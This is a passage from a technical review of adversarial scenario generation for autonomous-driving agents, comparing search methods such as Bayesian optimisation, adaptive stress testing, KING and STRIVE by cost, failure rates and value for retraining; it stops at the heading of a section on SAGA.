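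A search is more likely than a single test to produce a failure by chance, because it runs the agent many times. Suppose an agent passes any single run with probability 0.95, and the generator tries 20 variants that are all as easy as the base scenario. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In most such searches, the generator will stop and store a "hard" scenario that is no harder than the one it started from.

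An agent that crashes in one run out of 20 does need more training, but it is a mistake to conclude that the latest change to the scenario caused the crash. Training on the stored scenario will teach the agent about as much as training on the base scenario would have. The agent will also probably pass the stored scenario next time without having learned anything, which makes its progress look better than it is.

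Running each variant more times reduces the problem. The table compares four rules. Its middle columns give the probability of at least one false alarm among the 20 easy variants and the probability of detecting one variant that the agent fails 30 percent of the time.

| Rule for counting a variant as failed | False alarm in 20 easy variants | Notices a variant failed 30% of the time | Runs for 20 easy variants |
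|---|---|---|---|
| One run, any collision | 64% | 30% | 20 |
| Ten runs, at least 3 collisions | 21% | 62% | 200 |
| Ten runs, at least 4 collisions | 2% | 35% | 200 |
| One run; after a collision, nine more; at least 3 collisions in all | 7% | 24% | about 29 |

Ten runs with a limit of three collisions cut false alarms from 64 to 21 percent but take ten times as much computation. A limit of four almost eliminates false alarms but misses most of the moderately harder variants. The limit should therefore be higher when the generator will try more variants.

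Rerunning only the failures takes much less computation. It misses a harder variant whenever the agent gets through the initial run, but this matters little in a step-by-step search, because the generator will make the next variant harder still. For most training loops, this looks like the best tradeoff of the four. The reruns should use different random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices, because in a simulator as repeatable as MetaDrive, the same seed will almost always reproduce the same crash.

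Reruns can also overstate failure if the generator keeps only the lowest score. The agent with a 0.95 chance of passing each run would have a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of ten. Amini and colleagues saw this effect when they ran 20 batches of 50 random tests on Pylot, a modular driving system. Running each test once revealed 19 in which Pylot got too close to another vehicle, while keeping the worst of ten runs revealed 66.

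In tests of MultiSim, the researchers reran a sample of the failures five times in a simulator that had played no part in the search, and accepted only those that failed all five times. About 70 percent of the failures from two-simulator searches were accepted, against 65 percent from single-simulator searches. The comparison is slightly unfair to the single-simulator searches, because their failures had to recur in two other simulators instead of one. Such a strict rule makes sense for a bug report, but it discards too many scenarios for training, since one that the agent fails 80 percent of the time would be accepted only about a third of the time.

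### Estimating how often failures happen

Ghodsi and colleagues generated about 240 scenarios an hour by making one or two nearby cars drive towards the agent's car. Up to 80 of them, or a third, ended in an accident. That is a good yield for a scenario generator, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent would crash in ordinary traffic, where drivers rarely try to hit other cars.

The number of failures found also depends on the search method, so it doesn't measure the system's real accident rate. Chang and colleagues attacked the same cruise-control system with two methods, using 1,000 samples each. In a single lane of cars, a sampling method found 528 failures on average and a reinforcement-learning attacker found 104. On a multi-lane road, the sampling method found 118 and the attacker found 155.

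Estimating an accident rate requires scenarios in the proportions in which they occur in traffic. A validation test based on such driving also has a different stopping rule from a search. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the rule from ISO 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving. The car must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without a hazardous event, where A is the acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted risk of passing a car whose true rate is above A. The car fails if a hazardous event occurs before then. The rule follows the same reasoning as Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

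Simulated tests need many runs too. Estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs with plain sampling. If an event happens in one run out of 100,000, estimating its probability to within 10 percent takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number. It draws scenarios from an altered distribution in which accidents are more common, then gives each accident a weight that corrects for the alteration:

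$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(s_i)}{g(s_i)} \, \mathbf{1}\left[ f(s_i) \le \gamma \right]$$

Here p₀(s) is the probability density of scenario s in normal traffic and g(s) is its density in the altered distribution. The safety measure is f, and the last factor is 1 if f is at or below the threshold γ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly in one scenario out of 1,000, and the agent crashes in a tenth of those scenarios and in no others. The true crash probability is 1 in 10,000. If the altered distribution includes sudden braking in half of its scenarios, 1,000 runs will contain about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is also 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs of normal traffic, the agent would probably not have crashed.

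Finding a good altered distribution is the hard part. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of scenarios from the current distribution, runs them, and shifts the distribution towards scenarios like the most dangerous 1 percent or so. The agent's car shared a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with five others. The distribution covered the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights of the network that drove them, which had been trained on recordings of real drivers there. Over the rounds, the other cars came to box the agent in, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. The method changes scenarios in response to earlier results, but it doesn't stop at the first failure or retrain the agent.

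The altered distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as normal traffic, but the gain in precision was mixed. For an agent that drove by lidar, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated how often the time to collision fell below 0.14 seconds. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 8.9 per million for importance sampling and 14.1 for plain sampling. But importance sampling had already used 500,000 runs to learn the distribution. If plain sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error would have been about 4.6 per million.

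For a camera-based agent, whose simulations ran 15 times slower, learning took only 20,000 runs. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, importance sampling had a standard error of 18 per million after 50,000 runs, compared with 46 per million for plain sampling, so it was much more precise even counting the runs used for learning. At 0.25 seconds, where dangerous runs were more common, importance sampling had no advantage.

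The weights are also useful for training because they show which failures are likely in normal traffic, so engineers can deal with those first. O'Kelly and colleagues criticise methods that look for any crash because such methods lose the information about how likely each crash is.

Every estimate of this kind depends on p₀, the model of normal traffic. If real drivers brake suddenly twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate in the braking example will be half the true rate. If the altered distribution almost never includes some type of accident, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

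The step-by-step search in the training loop usually can't supply the weights needed to estimate how often the agent fails. Each scenario depends on the results of earlier ones, and the probability that the search would generate it is unknown. Engineers therefore have to measure the failure rate in a separate test, with scenarios drawn from a known distribution.

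## Choosing the next change by repeated trials

Once every run has a score, the generator can use the scores to select the next change. The simplest approach treats the agent as a black box, using only the result of each run and no information about how the agent chooses its actions. This works with any driving agent, including commercial software whose code is secret, but it can take a great many runs.

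Fixed steps and ranked categories are the easiest to program, but they rely on the programmer's guess about what is harder, which can be wrong for a particular agent. For example, lidar supplies its own light, so an agent that drives by lidar may do as well at night as by day, and a rule that darkness is harder would waste runs testing that agent in the dark. The generator can check a ranking by running the agent once in each category. This is practical for one parameter with four categories, but five such parameters have 1,024 combinations.

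### Estimating a slope from two runs

For a numeric parameter, the generator can measure which direction is harder. The method of finite differences compares two runs that differ in one parameter only. If f is the score, x the parameter's current value and h a small change, then

$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{f(x+h) - f(x)}{h}$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard when it is 30 metres from the agent's car, and the smallest time to collision in that run is 3.0 seconds. In a second run, the gap is 28 metres and the smallest time to collision is 2.8 seconds. The slope is (2.8 − 3.0)/(28 − 30), or 0.1 seconds per metre, so a shorter gap makes the scenario harder. If the slope stayed the same, the smallest time to collision would reach a failure threshold of 1 second at a gap of 10 metres. The slope will probably change, so the generator shortens the gap only part of the way to 10 metres and measures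 again.

Each parameter needs its own extra run, so a single step with ten parameters takes eleven runs. Chance can also distort the estimate. If each score can be off by 0.2 seconds in either direction, the estimated slope in the example could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, and the generator might lengthen the gap instead of shortening it. A larger h makes the estimate less sensitive to chance but may miss a bend in the curve.

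Following the slope also leads only to the nearest low point. Suppose the generator slows the car ahead until the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. Slowing the car further makes the agent overtake, and the score rises again. The search gets stuck at 1.5 seconds, although a fast car cutting in from the side might have caused a crash. This is a local optimum, where every small change raises the agent's score but a worse scenario exists elsewhere.

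### Bayesian optimisation

In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model uses all earlier runs to predict the score at settings the generator hasn't tried, and a rule picks the next setting from those predictions.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar scores. A formula called the kernel defines how strongly the scores at two settings x and x′ are related:

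$$c(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here σ_f is the overall standard deviation of the scores. The length scale ℓ_i is roughly how far parameter i can move before the score becomes unpredictable. The program picks both to fit the results so far. For any untried setting x, the model then gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ:

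$$\mu(x) = c_x^{\top} C^{-1} y \qquad\qquad \sigma^2(x) = c(x,x) - c_x^{\top} C^{-1} c_x$$

The vector y holds the scores so far, minus their average. The matrix C holds the kernel values between all pairs of settings already tried, and c_x holds the values between x and each of those settings. If the scores are noisy, the program adds the noise variance to the diagonal of C.

With only one run, the formulas are easy to work out by hand. Suppose σ_f is 1, the length scale is 4 metres, and the agent scored 0.5 above average with a pedestrian at 20 metres. For a pedestrian at 18 metres, the model predicts a score 0.44 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At 12 metres, it predicts 0.07 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The run at 20 metres therefore helps predict the score at 18 metres but is almost no help at 12 metres.

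A common rule is to try the setting with the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Take κ = 2 and two candidates. One has a predicted score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives 0.50. The other has a predicted score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives 0.30. The generator tries the second, even though its predicted score is higher, because the real score could easily be much lower. If the run does return 0.7, the uncertainty there disappears and the first candidate becomes the better choice. With κ below about 0.67, the generator would have started with the first candidate.

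The 2019 CARLA experiment by three of the patent's inventors used Bayesian optimisation. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025) show how much the results depend on the rule for picking the next setting. They tested a planner that follows or overtakes a car on a straight two-lane road. The search could change both cars' speeds and the gap between them. The planner failed by either driving off the road or finding no valid path from the starting position.

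Thompson sampling and probability of improvement are two rules for choosing which setting to test next. Thompson sampling draws one random curve that is consistent with the results so far and tries the worst point on it. Probability of improvement tries the setting most likely to be worse than the worst one found so far, which favours small changes near a known failure. In searches scored by how far the car strayed sideways, Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure, but probability of improvement missed one of them in five searches out of ten because it kept sampling around the first failure it found.

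Awasthi and colleagues also ran every combination on a grid of 1,331 settings, and report that Bayesian optimisation found both kinds of failure in fewer than 100 runs on average. They then added wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane, for a grid of 19,800 settings, and report a saving of two orders of magnitude. These comparisons overstate the method's advantage, because running the full grid finds every failure on it, while the search stopped after one of each kind. Failures were also common. On the smaller grid, 56 settings ended off the road and 52 had no valid path, so picking settings at random would find one of each kind after about 37 runs on average. On the larger grid, where nearly a third of the settings ended off the road, it would take about 28. The study is good evidence about which rule gets stuck, but it doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation beats random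 choice on this planner.

### Too many parameters

Bayesian optimisation becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each run is informative about a region that spans a fifth of every parameter's range. With three parameters there are 125 such regions, with six there are 15,625, and with ten there are nearly 10 million. After a hundred runs with ten parameters, the model's predictions are still uncertain almost everywhere, so the generator's choice of settings is little better than random. The time needed to invert C also grows with the cube of the number of runs. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit of common black-box methods at about 20 parameters.

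One remedy is to describe complicated behaviour with few numbers. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches only over the position that another car is trying to reach. ProSim, a traffic simulator trained on recordings, then steers and brakes that car towards the goal as a human driver might, reacting to the agent's car on the way.

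The agent under test was a planner that wanted to move into the right-hand lane and assumed that other cars keep their lane and speed. Mondelli and colleagues made 75 runs from each of three starting positions, and another 75 with goals spread evenly over the same area. The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Other car starts | Evenly spread goals | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
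| In front | 0% | 16% |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

This is a fairer comparison than one with a full grid, since both methods had the same number of runs. The failures also made sense. When the other car was in front, it braked and the agent hit it from behind. When the other car was behind, it overtook and merged into the lane the agent was entering. The other car's paths were about as varied as they were with evenly spread goals.

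The method can't produce every kind of danger. Mondelli and colleagues point out that a goal position doesn't describe a drunk or distracted driver, and that a simulator trained on ordinary traffic reproduces unusual behaviour poorly. They tested one planner against one other car, used all 75 runs even if the planner had already failed, and didn't retrain the planner.

### Moving recorded cars and redrawing the lidar data

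*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, CVPR 2021) applied black-box search to agents that drive by lidar. Its base scenarios were six-second recordings of city traffic, chosen because many of the paths open to the agent's car would have led to a collision.

The generator picks a nearby vehicle and changes its starting position, heading and speed, then its acceleration and steering over the following seconds. A simple physical model of a vehicle turns these numbers into a path. The generator rules out paths that leave the road, hit another road user or would have hit the car that made the recording.

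When the search moves a vehicle, such as a bus, the program has to edit the recorded lidar data to match. It deletes the laser points that came from the bus and fills the gap with simulated points from a 3D model of the background. It then adds simulated points for the bus at its new position and deletes the points that the bus would now hide from the sensor. The search can therefore find perception failures, such as a collision with a pedestrian whom the agent couldn't see behind the bus.

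Wang and colleagues compared five searches on P3, an agent that turns lidar data into a planned path. The danger score rose when P3's plan departed from the human driver's path or led to a collision.

| Search | Runs per scenario | P3 collides within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | – | 8.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Slope estimated from random probes | 400 | 19.1% |
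| The same, reusing earlier slope estimates | 100 | 14.6% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |

The genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidate paths and makes new ones by randomly altering the most dangerous. Random search changes one number at a time and reverses the change if it doesn't raise the danger score. Bayesian optimisation found the most collisions with the fewest runs. Wang and colleagues think this is because the search has few parameters and the score changes abruptly, which makes slopes unreliable. Changing two vehicles at once instead of one raised P3's collision rate slightly, from 32.0 percent in the paper's main results to 33.5 percent. Changing five lowered it to 26.9 percent, probably because physically plausible combinations of paths were harder to find with more vehicles.

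Wang and colleagues generated more than 4,000 scenarios, while the earlier studies they cite each covered one or two traffic situations. The four driving systems they tested had collision rates of 8.5 to 20.4 percent on the original recordings and 25.2 to 42.2 percent on the generated scenarios, so most of the test scenarios did not end in a crash.

These rates come from a simplified test in which the agent receives one second of lidar data, plans the next five seconds, and cannot revise the plan while the simulator runs it. On the road, an agent replans many times a second, so it might avoid some of these collisions.

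Wang and colleagues then retrained P3 on generated scenarios. P3 learns by imitating the human driver's recorded path, which it could still do in these scenarios because the program had ruled out any change that would block that path. The collision rate fell from 32.0 to 17.7 percent on the adversarial test scenarios and from 8.5 to 7.3 percent on the original recordings.

Wang and colleagues achieved about three quarters of that improvement without a generator. When they retrained P3 on difficult real recordings instead, the collision rate on the adversarial scenarios fell to 21.1 percent, and the rate on the original recordings fell slightly further, to 7.0 percent. The test scenarios also appear to have been made to defeat the old version of P3, so a new search against the retrained version would be a harder test. The retrained P3 also collided less often on scenarios made to defeat the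 three other systems, for example in 10.8 percent of one set instead of 13.1, so its improvement wasn't limited to scenarios built around its own failures.

AdvSim covers much of the training loop. It changes scenarios step by step in response to the agent's results, and it used these scenarios for retraining. But it has no failure threshold, so it always uses its full number of runs and keeps the worst result, and it did the retraining only once.

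### Adversaries that learn to cause failures

The generator can use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding it for making the driving agent fail, instead of fixing the adversary's path before the run.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, took their method from the testing of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a collision to happen, according to a probability model of the agent's surroundings. In their experiment, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The model assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking as they are and that measurement errors average zero. The adversary's reward is

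$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at each step before that} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \end{cases}$$

M is the distance, in standard deviations, between the adversary's choices at that step and their expected values under the model, and D is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. If a pedestrian walks straight into the car's path and there are no measurement errors, the adversary receives no penalty. If the pedestrian swerves, with M = 3 on ten steps, the penalty is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. The first collision therefore gives the adversary a higher reward, but either gives a far higher reward than no collision. Before the adversary has caused its first collision, it can still improve its reward by reducing D.

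The reward only approximates likelihood. One violent swerve with M = 10 is penalized by 2.4, while ten mild swerves with M = 1 each are penalized by 6.9 in total, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the violent swerve. But under the bell-shaped distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the violent swerve is far less likely than the ten mild ones.

The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In one version of the scenario, the adversary exploited this by having a pedestrian keep walking, and Koren and colleagues blame the car for the resulting collision. In the other two versions, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blame the pedestrian. They searched for the most likely collision of any kind, without a performance threshold, and didn't retrain the driving software.

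Reinforcement learning can also build a scenario one change at a time. Liu and colleagues trained an editor that, at each step, can add a vehicle, alter or replace an existing vehicle's path, block part of the road, or stop. Adding vehicles helps when no existing vehicle can do much harm.

Liu and colleagues score the editor by counting how many of a fixed list of plans are still safe for the agent's car. If the car could safely go straight or move left, and the editor puts a vehicle in the left lane, the count drops from two to one. A score based on the smallest distance would give the editor no credit for this if the added vehicle is no closer to the agent's car than the others. The editor loses points if no safe plan remains, and also for unlikely behaviour. Counting safe plans doesn't involve running the agent, so the score isn't tailored to a particular agent's weaknesses.

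Across two planners and several road types, the edited scenarios led to a collision 7.8 percent of the time. STRIVE, which uses gradients through a learned traffic model, reached 4.3 percent, AdvSim's method 3.7 percent, and an earlier form of Bayesian optimisation 1.1 percent. An editor that could only alter existing paths reached 3.2 percent, and allowing it to add vehicles raised this to 5.6 percent. The editor's extra options therefore explain much of its advantage. Liu and colleagues used the scenarios for testing and didn't retrain the planners on them.

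Collision rates from different papers can hardly be compared. AdvSim's rate is 3.7 percent here and 32.0 percent against P3, but Wang and colleagues chose recordings in which a collision was already close, Liu and colleagues left out the step that discards unpromising scenarios, and the driving agents were different.

### What the searches cost

The learned pedestrian adversary needed about 800,000 simulator steps in each of the one-pedestrian versions and a million in the version with two. Since a run lasts at most 100 steps, that is at least 8,000 runs, compared with 75 for the Bayesian searches of Wang and Mondelli and their colleagues. The adversary also had a much larger problem to solve, because it sets six numbers per pedestrian at each step. That is up to 600 per pedestrian in a run, far more than Bayesian optimisation can handle.

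Koren and colleagues also tried tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising ones further. A single search took an average of 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million simulator steps in the three versions. They report a need for up to 1.6 billion steps because they multiply the average by 100 to allow for repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning took fewer steps than a single tree search in two versions, but far more in the version where the pedestrian only had to keep walking.

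Thousands of runs are practical in a simple simulator. In one that draws camera images, each run could plausibly take 30 seconds, so 8,000 runs would take almost three days on one machine. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) makes a similar point about sampling-based searches, which assume that simulation takes little computation and ignore the computation needed to generate each test.

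Awasthi and colleagues object that a learned adversary has to be retrained each time the driving software changes, and in a training loop the policy changes after every round. The adversary could continue from its existing weights, which should be quicker than starting afresh, but it would still need new runs in every round. Bayesian optimisation also has to discard its old scores, since they describe the old policy, but it has only a few dozen to replace.

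The cruise-control study by Chang and colleagues shows why search methods should be compared by simulation time as well as by number of runs. On the multi-lane road, where the driving system could change lanes as well as keep its distance, the learned attacker found more failures than the cross-entropy sampling method in the same number of samples. But each of its simulations took 7.2 seconds, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy, so it needed about 47 seconds of simulation per failure and cross-entropy needed 19. In the single lane, the figures were 70 and 7 seconds. Cross-entropy therefore found failures faster on both roads, although the learned attacker's failures on the multi-lane road scored higher for risk, a measure that included speed at impact.

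### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that gets stuck may return many similar failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran adaptive stress testing with two cars and two pedestrians and searched for 25 failures. In every one, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then added a reward for differing from earlier failures. To measure the difference, the program divides each path into the same number of segments and averages the distance between corresponding segments. With the same number of search iterations, 15 of the 25 failures were still of the old kind, but in four the car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six one car got too close to the other.

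Learned adversaries don't reliably produce more variety than sampling does. Chang and colleagues argue that sampling methods are prone to local optima when there are many parameters. In the single lane, the learned attacker did better on both of their measures of how well the failures covered the range of possibilities. On the multi-lane road, it did slightly better on one and clearly worse on the other. They also conclude that its failures were more realistic, but the evidence is weak because the differences from normal driving varied so much between the four repetitions.

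A learned adversary can also get stuck because it always practises from similar starting positions. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in two stages. First, an adversary on a simulated two-lane highway learned to make the agent crash by timing its lane changes, acceleration and braking. A genetic algorithm then varied the two cars' starting positions, lanes and speeds while the adversary repeated the actions that had caused a crash and the agent reacted anew. *Dynasto* counted only crashes in which the adversary had left the agent a safe distance.

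With the same number of test runs, the two stages together found 60 to 70 percent more of these crashes than the learned adversary alone. For each of the two driving agents, roughly 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 groups with similar sequences of events. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried running both searches at the same time, but running one after the other produced about 20 percent more groups. They didn't retrain the driving agents. Replaying an adversary's old actions from new starting positions takes little computation, so a training loop could use this second stage after each round of training, before retraining the adversary.

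## Choosing the next change with gradients and learned traffic models

Finite differences need one extra run for each parameter. If the generator controls the steering and acceleration of four cars at 80 moments in a run, it has 640 parameters, and each step takes 641 runs. If a program can differentiate the simulator's equations, one run is enough to calculate how every parameter affects the score.

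### Passing a gradient back through a run

Suppose the generator controls a car ahead of the agent's car and has to shorten the gap between them within 20 steps of a quarter of a second each. With Δ for the length of a step, the car's speed v and position x follow from its acceleration a:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\,\Delta$$

The effect of each acceleration on the final position is then

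$$\frac{\partial x_{20}}{\partial a_t} = \Delta^2\,(19 - t)$$

Braking 1 m/s² harder during the first step leaves the car 1.19 metres further back at the end of the run, because it drives more slowly from then on. Braking that much harder in the second-to-last step moves it back by only 6 centimetres. The generator therefore changes all the accelerations together and changes the early ones most.

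Steering makes the equations more complicated, but software can still use the chain rule to work backwards through the steps. Engineers also use this calculation, called backpropagation, to train neural networks. Backpropagation requires a derivative for every step, which CARLA's physics engine doesn't supply.

### KING: gradients through a simple car model

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by moving the cars with the kinematic bicycle model instead of CARLA's physics. The model treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and calculates its next position, heading and speed from its steering and acceleration. It has no term for grip, so a search that relies on it can't find a crash caused by ice.

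Each base scenario lasts 20 seconds and has one, two or four adversaries, which at first drive normally along routes close to the agent's. The parameters are each adversary's steering and acceleration at 80 moments. In every iteration, the program simulates the run with the agent reacting, calculates a cost, passes the gradient back through the run and adjusts the controls. The cost is

$$C = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d_{i}(t) \;+\; \lambda\,C_{\text{adv}} \;+\; \gamma\,C_{\text{road}}$$

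where d_i(t) is the distance between the agent's car and adversary i at time t. The second term penalises adversaries that come too close to each other, and the third penalises those that near the edge of the road. Only the closest adversary counts in the first term, so the search doesn't send all of them at the agent. It stops as soon as the agent's car collides with an adversary. A run in which an adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary doesn't count as a success.

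KING's gradient leaves out the agent's reaction to the adversary. If the car ahead brakes, the agent sees this and brakes too, so the adversary's controls also affect the agent's position. Including that effect would mean passing the gradient back through the agent's policy and the program that draws what the agent sees. In the earlier example, if the agent responds to the harder braking by ending up 1 metre further back, the gap shrinks by 0.19 metres, while KING's gradient predicts 1.19. The gradient's direction is still right in this case, but if the agent's reaction cancelled the whole effect, the gradient would still point towards harder braking, which would not shrink the gap.

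Skipping the indirect path makes each iteration faster and lets the method attack agents that aren't differentiable. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the searches on 80 routes at each of the three traffic densities, allowing three minutes on one graphics processor per search.

| Search | Collision found | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| KING | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| KING with the indirect path | 75.8% | 3.27 |
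| CMA-ES (an evolutionary search) | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 |

KING reports a success rate 20 percent higher than black-box search. The comparison is with CMA-ES, and the difference is 14 percentage points. Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search, as expected with 160 to 640 parameters. Gradients saved the most time in the largest search, which had four adversaries. There, KING needed 6.4 seconds to find collisions in half the scenarios, while CMA-ES needed 9.4. With one adversary, random search was slightly faster than KING.

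These results are for AIM-BEV, an agent that plans from a map-like view of its surroundings and whose whole simulation is differentiable. KING also caused collisions in at least 80 percent of scenarios with TransFuser, which drives using camera and lidar and depends on CARLA's non-differentiable graphics. KING can therefore work even when the agent has no usable gradients. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path will matter more once an agent becomes robust to attacks. If so, KING's shortcut would work worst in the later rounds of a training loop.

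### What AIM-BEV learned from KING's scenarios

AIM-BEV learns by imitating an expert, in this case a rule-based program that read the exact state of the traffic from the simulator and used it to forecast where the adversaries would go. The expert found no safe path in about a fifth of the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those. From the rest they built a set of about 300 scenarios, kept 20 percent for testing, and fine-tuned AIM-BEV on the expert's driving in the remaining 80 percent. The table gives the crash rates after fine-tuning.

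| Fine-tuned on | Held-out KING scenarios | Hand-written junction scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenarios | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The drop from 100 percent exaggerates the benefit because the researchers had selected scenarios in which AIM-BEV crashed, and the adversaries repeat the movements found by the search. An agent that arrives a moment earlier or later may avoid the crash without having learned anything about danger. More training on ordinary driving alone lowered the rate to 57 percent, so the fall from 57 to 29 percent is a fairer measure of what the hard scenarios added.

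The junction scenarios are better evidence, because KING did not generate them. AIM-BEV crashed on about 14 of the 82 routes before fine-tuning and about 7 after training on both kinds of data. The expert crashed on 3. Training on KING's scenarios alone prevented slightly more crashes, but the agent then completed less of its routes (91.9 percent against 94.4).

KING comes close to the full training loop. It changes the scenario step by step, using the agent's latest run each time, stops at a collision and supplies scenarios for retraining. But Hanselmann and colleagues didn't run a new search against the improved agent.

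### STRIVE: searching inside a learned traffic model

The bicycle model rules out impossible movements but still allows implausible ones, such as a driver swerving across two lanes for no reason. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with STRIVE, which searches within a model of how people drive.

The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses each vehicle's future path into a short list of numbers and whose decoder turns such a list back into a path. The latent space is the set of all possible lists. The model can also estimate how likely a point in this space is, given the map and the vehicles' past motion. The researchers trained it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city traffic.

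STRIVE takes an eight-second recording, keeps the first two seconds, and changes the latent numbers that determine how every vehicle except the agent's moves in the other six. It doesn't choose an adversary in advance, but gives the most weight to whichever vehicle comes closest to the agent's car. The loss falls as that vehicle gets nearer, and rises if the traffic vehicles move in unlikely ways, stray far from the recording, leave the road or hit each other.

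The recordings contain no collisions, so a strict penalty for unlikely driving made collisions difficult to cause. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed the penalty for the vehicle closest to a collision. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this as a recurring tension in the field, since searching only for collisions can produce unrealistic behaviour but strict realism can make the search less effective.

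Unlike KING, STRIVE passes gradients through a stand-in for the agent, which is a traffic model's prediction of the planner's path. At each step, the real planner drives the current scenario, and STRIVE adjusts the prediction to match the path the planner took before passing the gradient through it. For a rule-based planner, the predicted and true positions differed by 1.23 metres at the end of the search, which is tolerable for a car about 4 metres long. If the prediction were much less accurate, the search would aim vehicles at places where the agent's car never goes.

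For each collision, a second optimisation keeps the other vehicles on their dangerous paths and searches the latent space for a likely path the agent's car could take to avoid them. If it finds none, the program discards the scenario.

The rule-based planner collided in 1.2 percent of the original recordings and in 27.4 percent of the same recordings after STRIVE changed them. The second optimisation found a path that avoided the collision in 86.8 percent of those cases. The researchers also compared STRIVE with a search like AdvSim's, which directly changes one car's acceleration and steering. For this comparison, they used a planner that only replays the recorded path. STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard (0.98 m/s² against 2.00) and hit the edge of the drivable area less often (10.8 percent against 16.5).

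### Tuning a planner on STRIVE's scenarios

The rule-based planner has no network weights to train, so Rempe and colleagues tried many combinations of its settings, such as maximum speed and how it calculates the chance of a collision, and kept the combination with the fewest collisions.

With settings chosen on ordinary traffic, the planner collided in 68.6 percent of the held-out hard scenarios and 4.6 percent of the ordinary ones. Adding hard scenarios to the tuning set lowered the collision rate in hard scenarios to 51.4 percent but raised it in ordinary ones to 6.0 percent. The planner had to use the same settings for both kinds of traffic, which made it drive too aggressively in ordinary traffic. The researchers then gave it a second group of settings for dangerous moments and trained a classifier to switch between the two groups based on the last two seconds of traffic. With this change,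 the planner collided in 54.3 percent of the hard scenarios and 4.6 percent of the ordinary ones.

More than half of the hard scenarios still ended in a crash, partly because the planner can't change lanes. In most of the head-on and rear collisions used for tuning, every combination of settings failed. Even if the traffic model contains a way to avoid a crash, it doesn't help a planner that can't perform the maneuver. In this case, the search was more useful for revealing a missing ability than for tuning existing ones.

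STRIVE is also slow. A scenario with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes. Only about 24 percent of searches end in an avoidable collision, so collecting 300 such scenarios takes around 1,260 searches, or nearly six days on one machine. KING limits each search to three minutes, and roughly 60 percent of its searches give a usable scenario, so collecting 300 takes at most 25 hours. The comparison is rough because the planners and computers differed, but six days is too long to repeat after every round of training. In Rempe and colleagues' tests, finite differences were about 40 times slower than gradients and took several hours per scenario.

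### SAGA: a small change to KING

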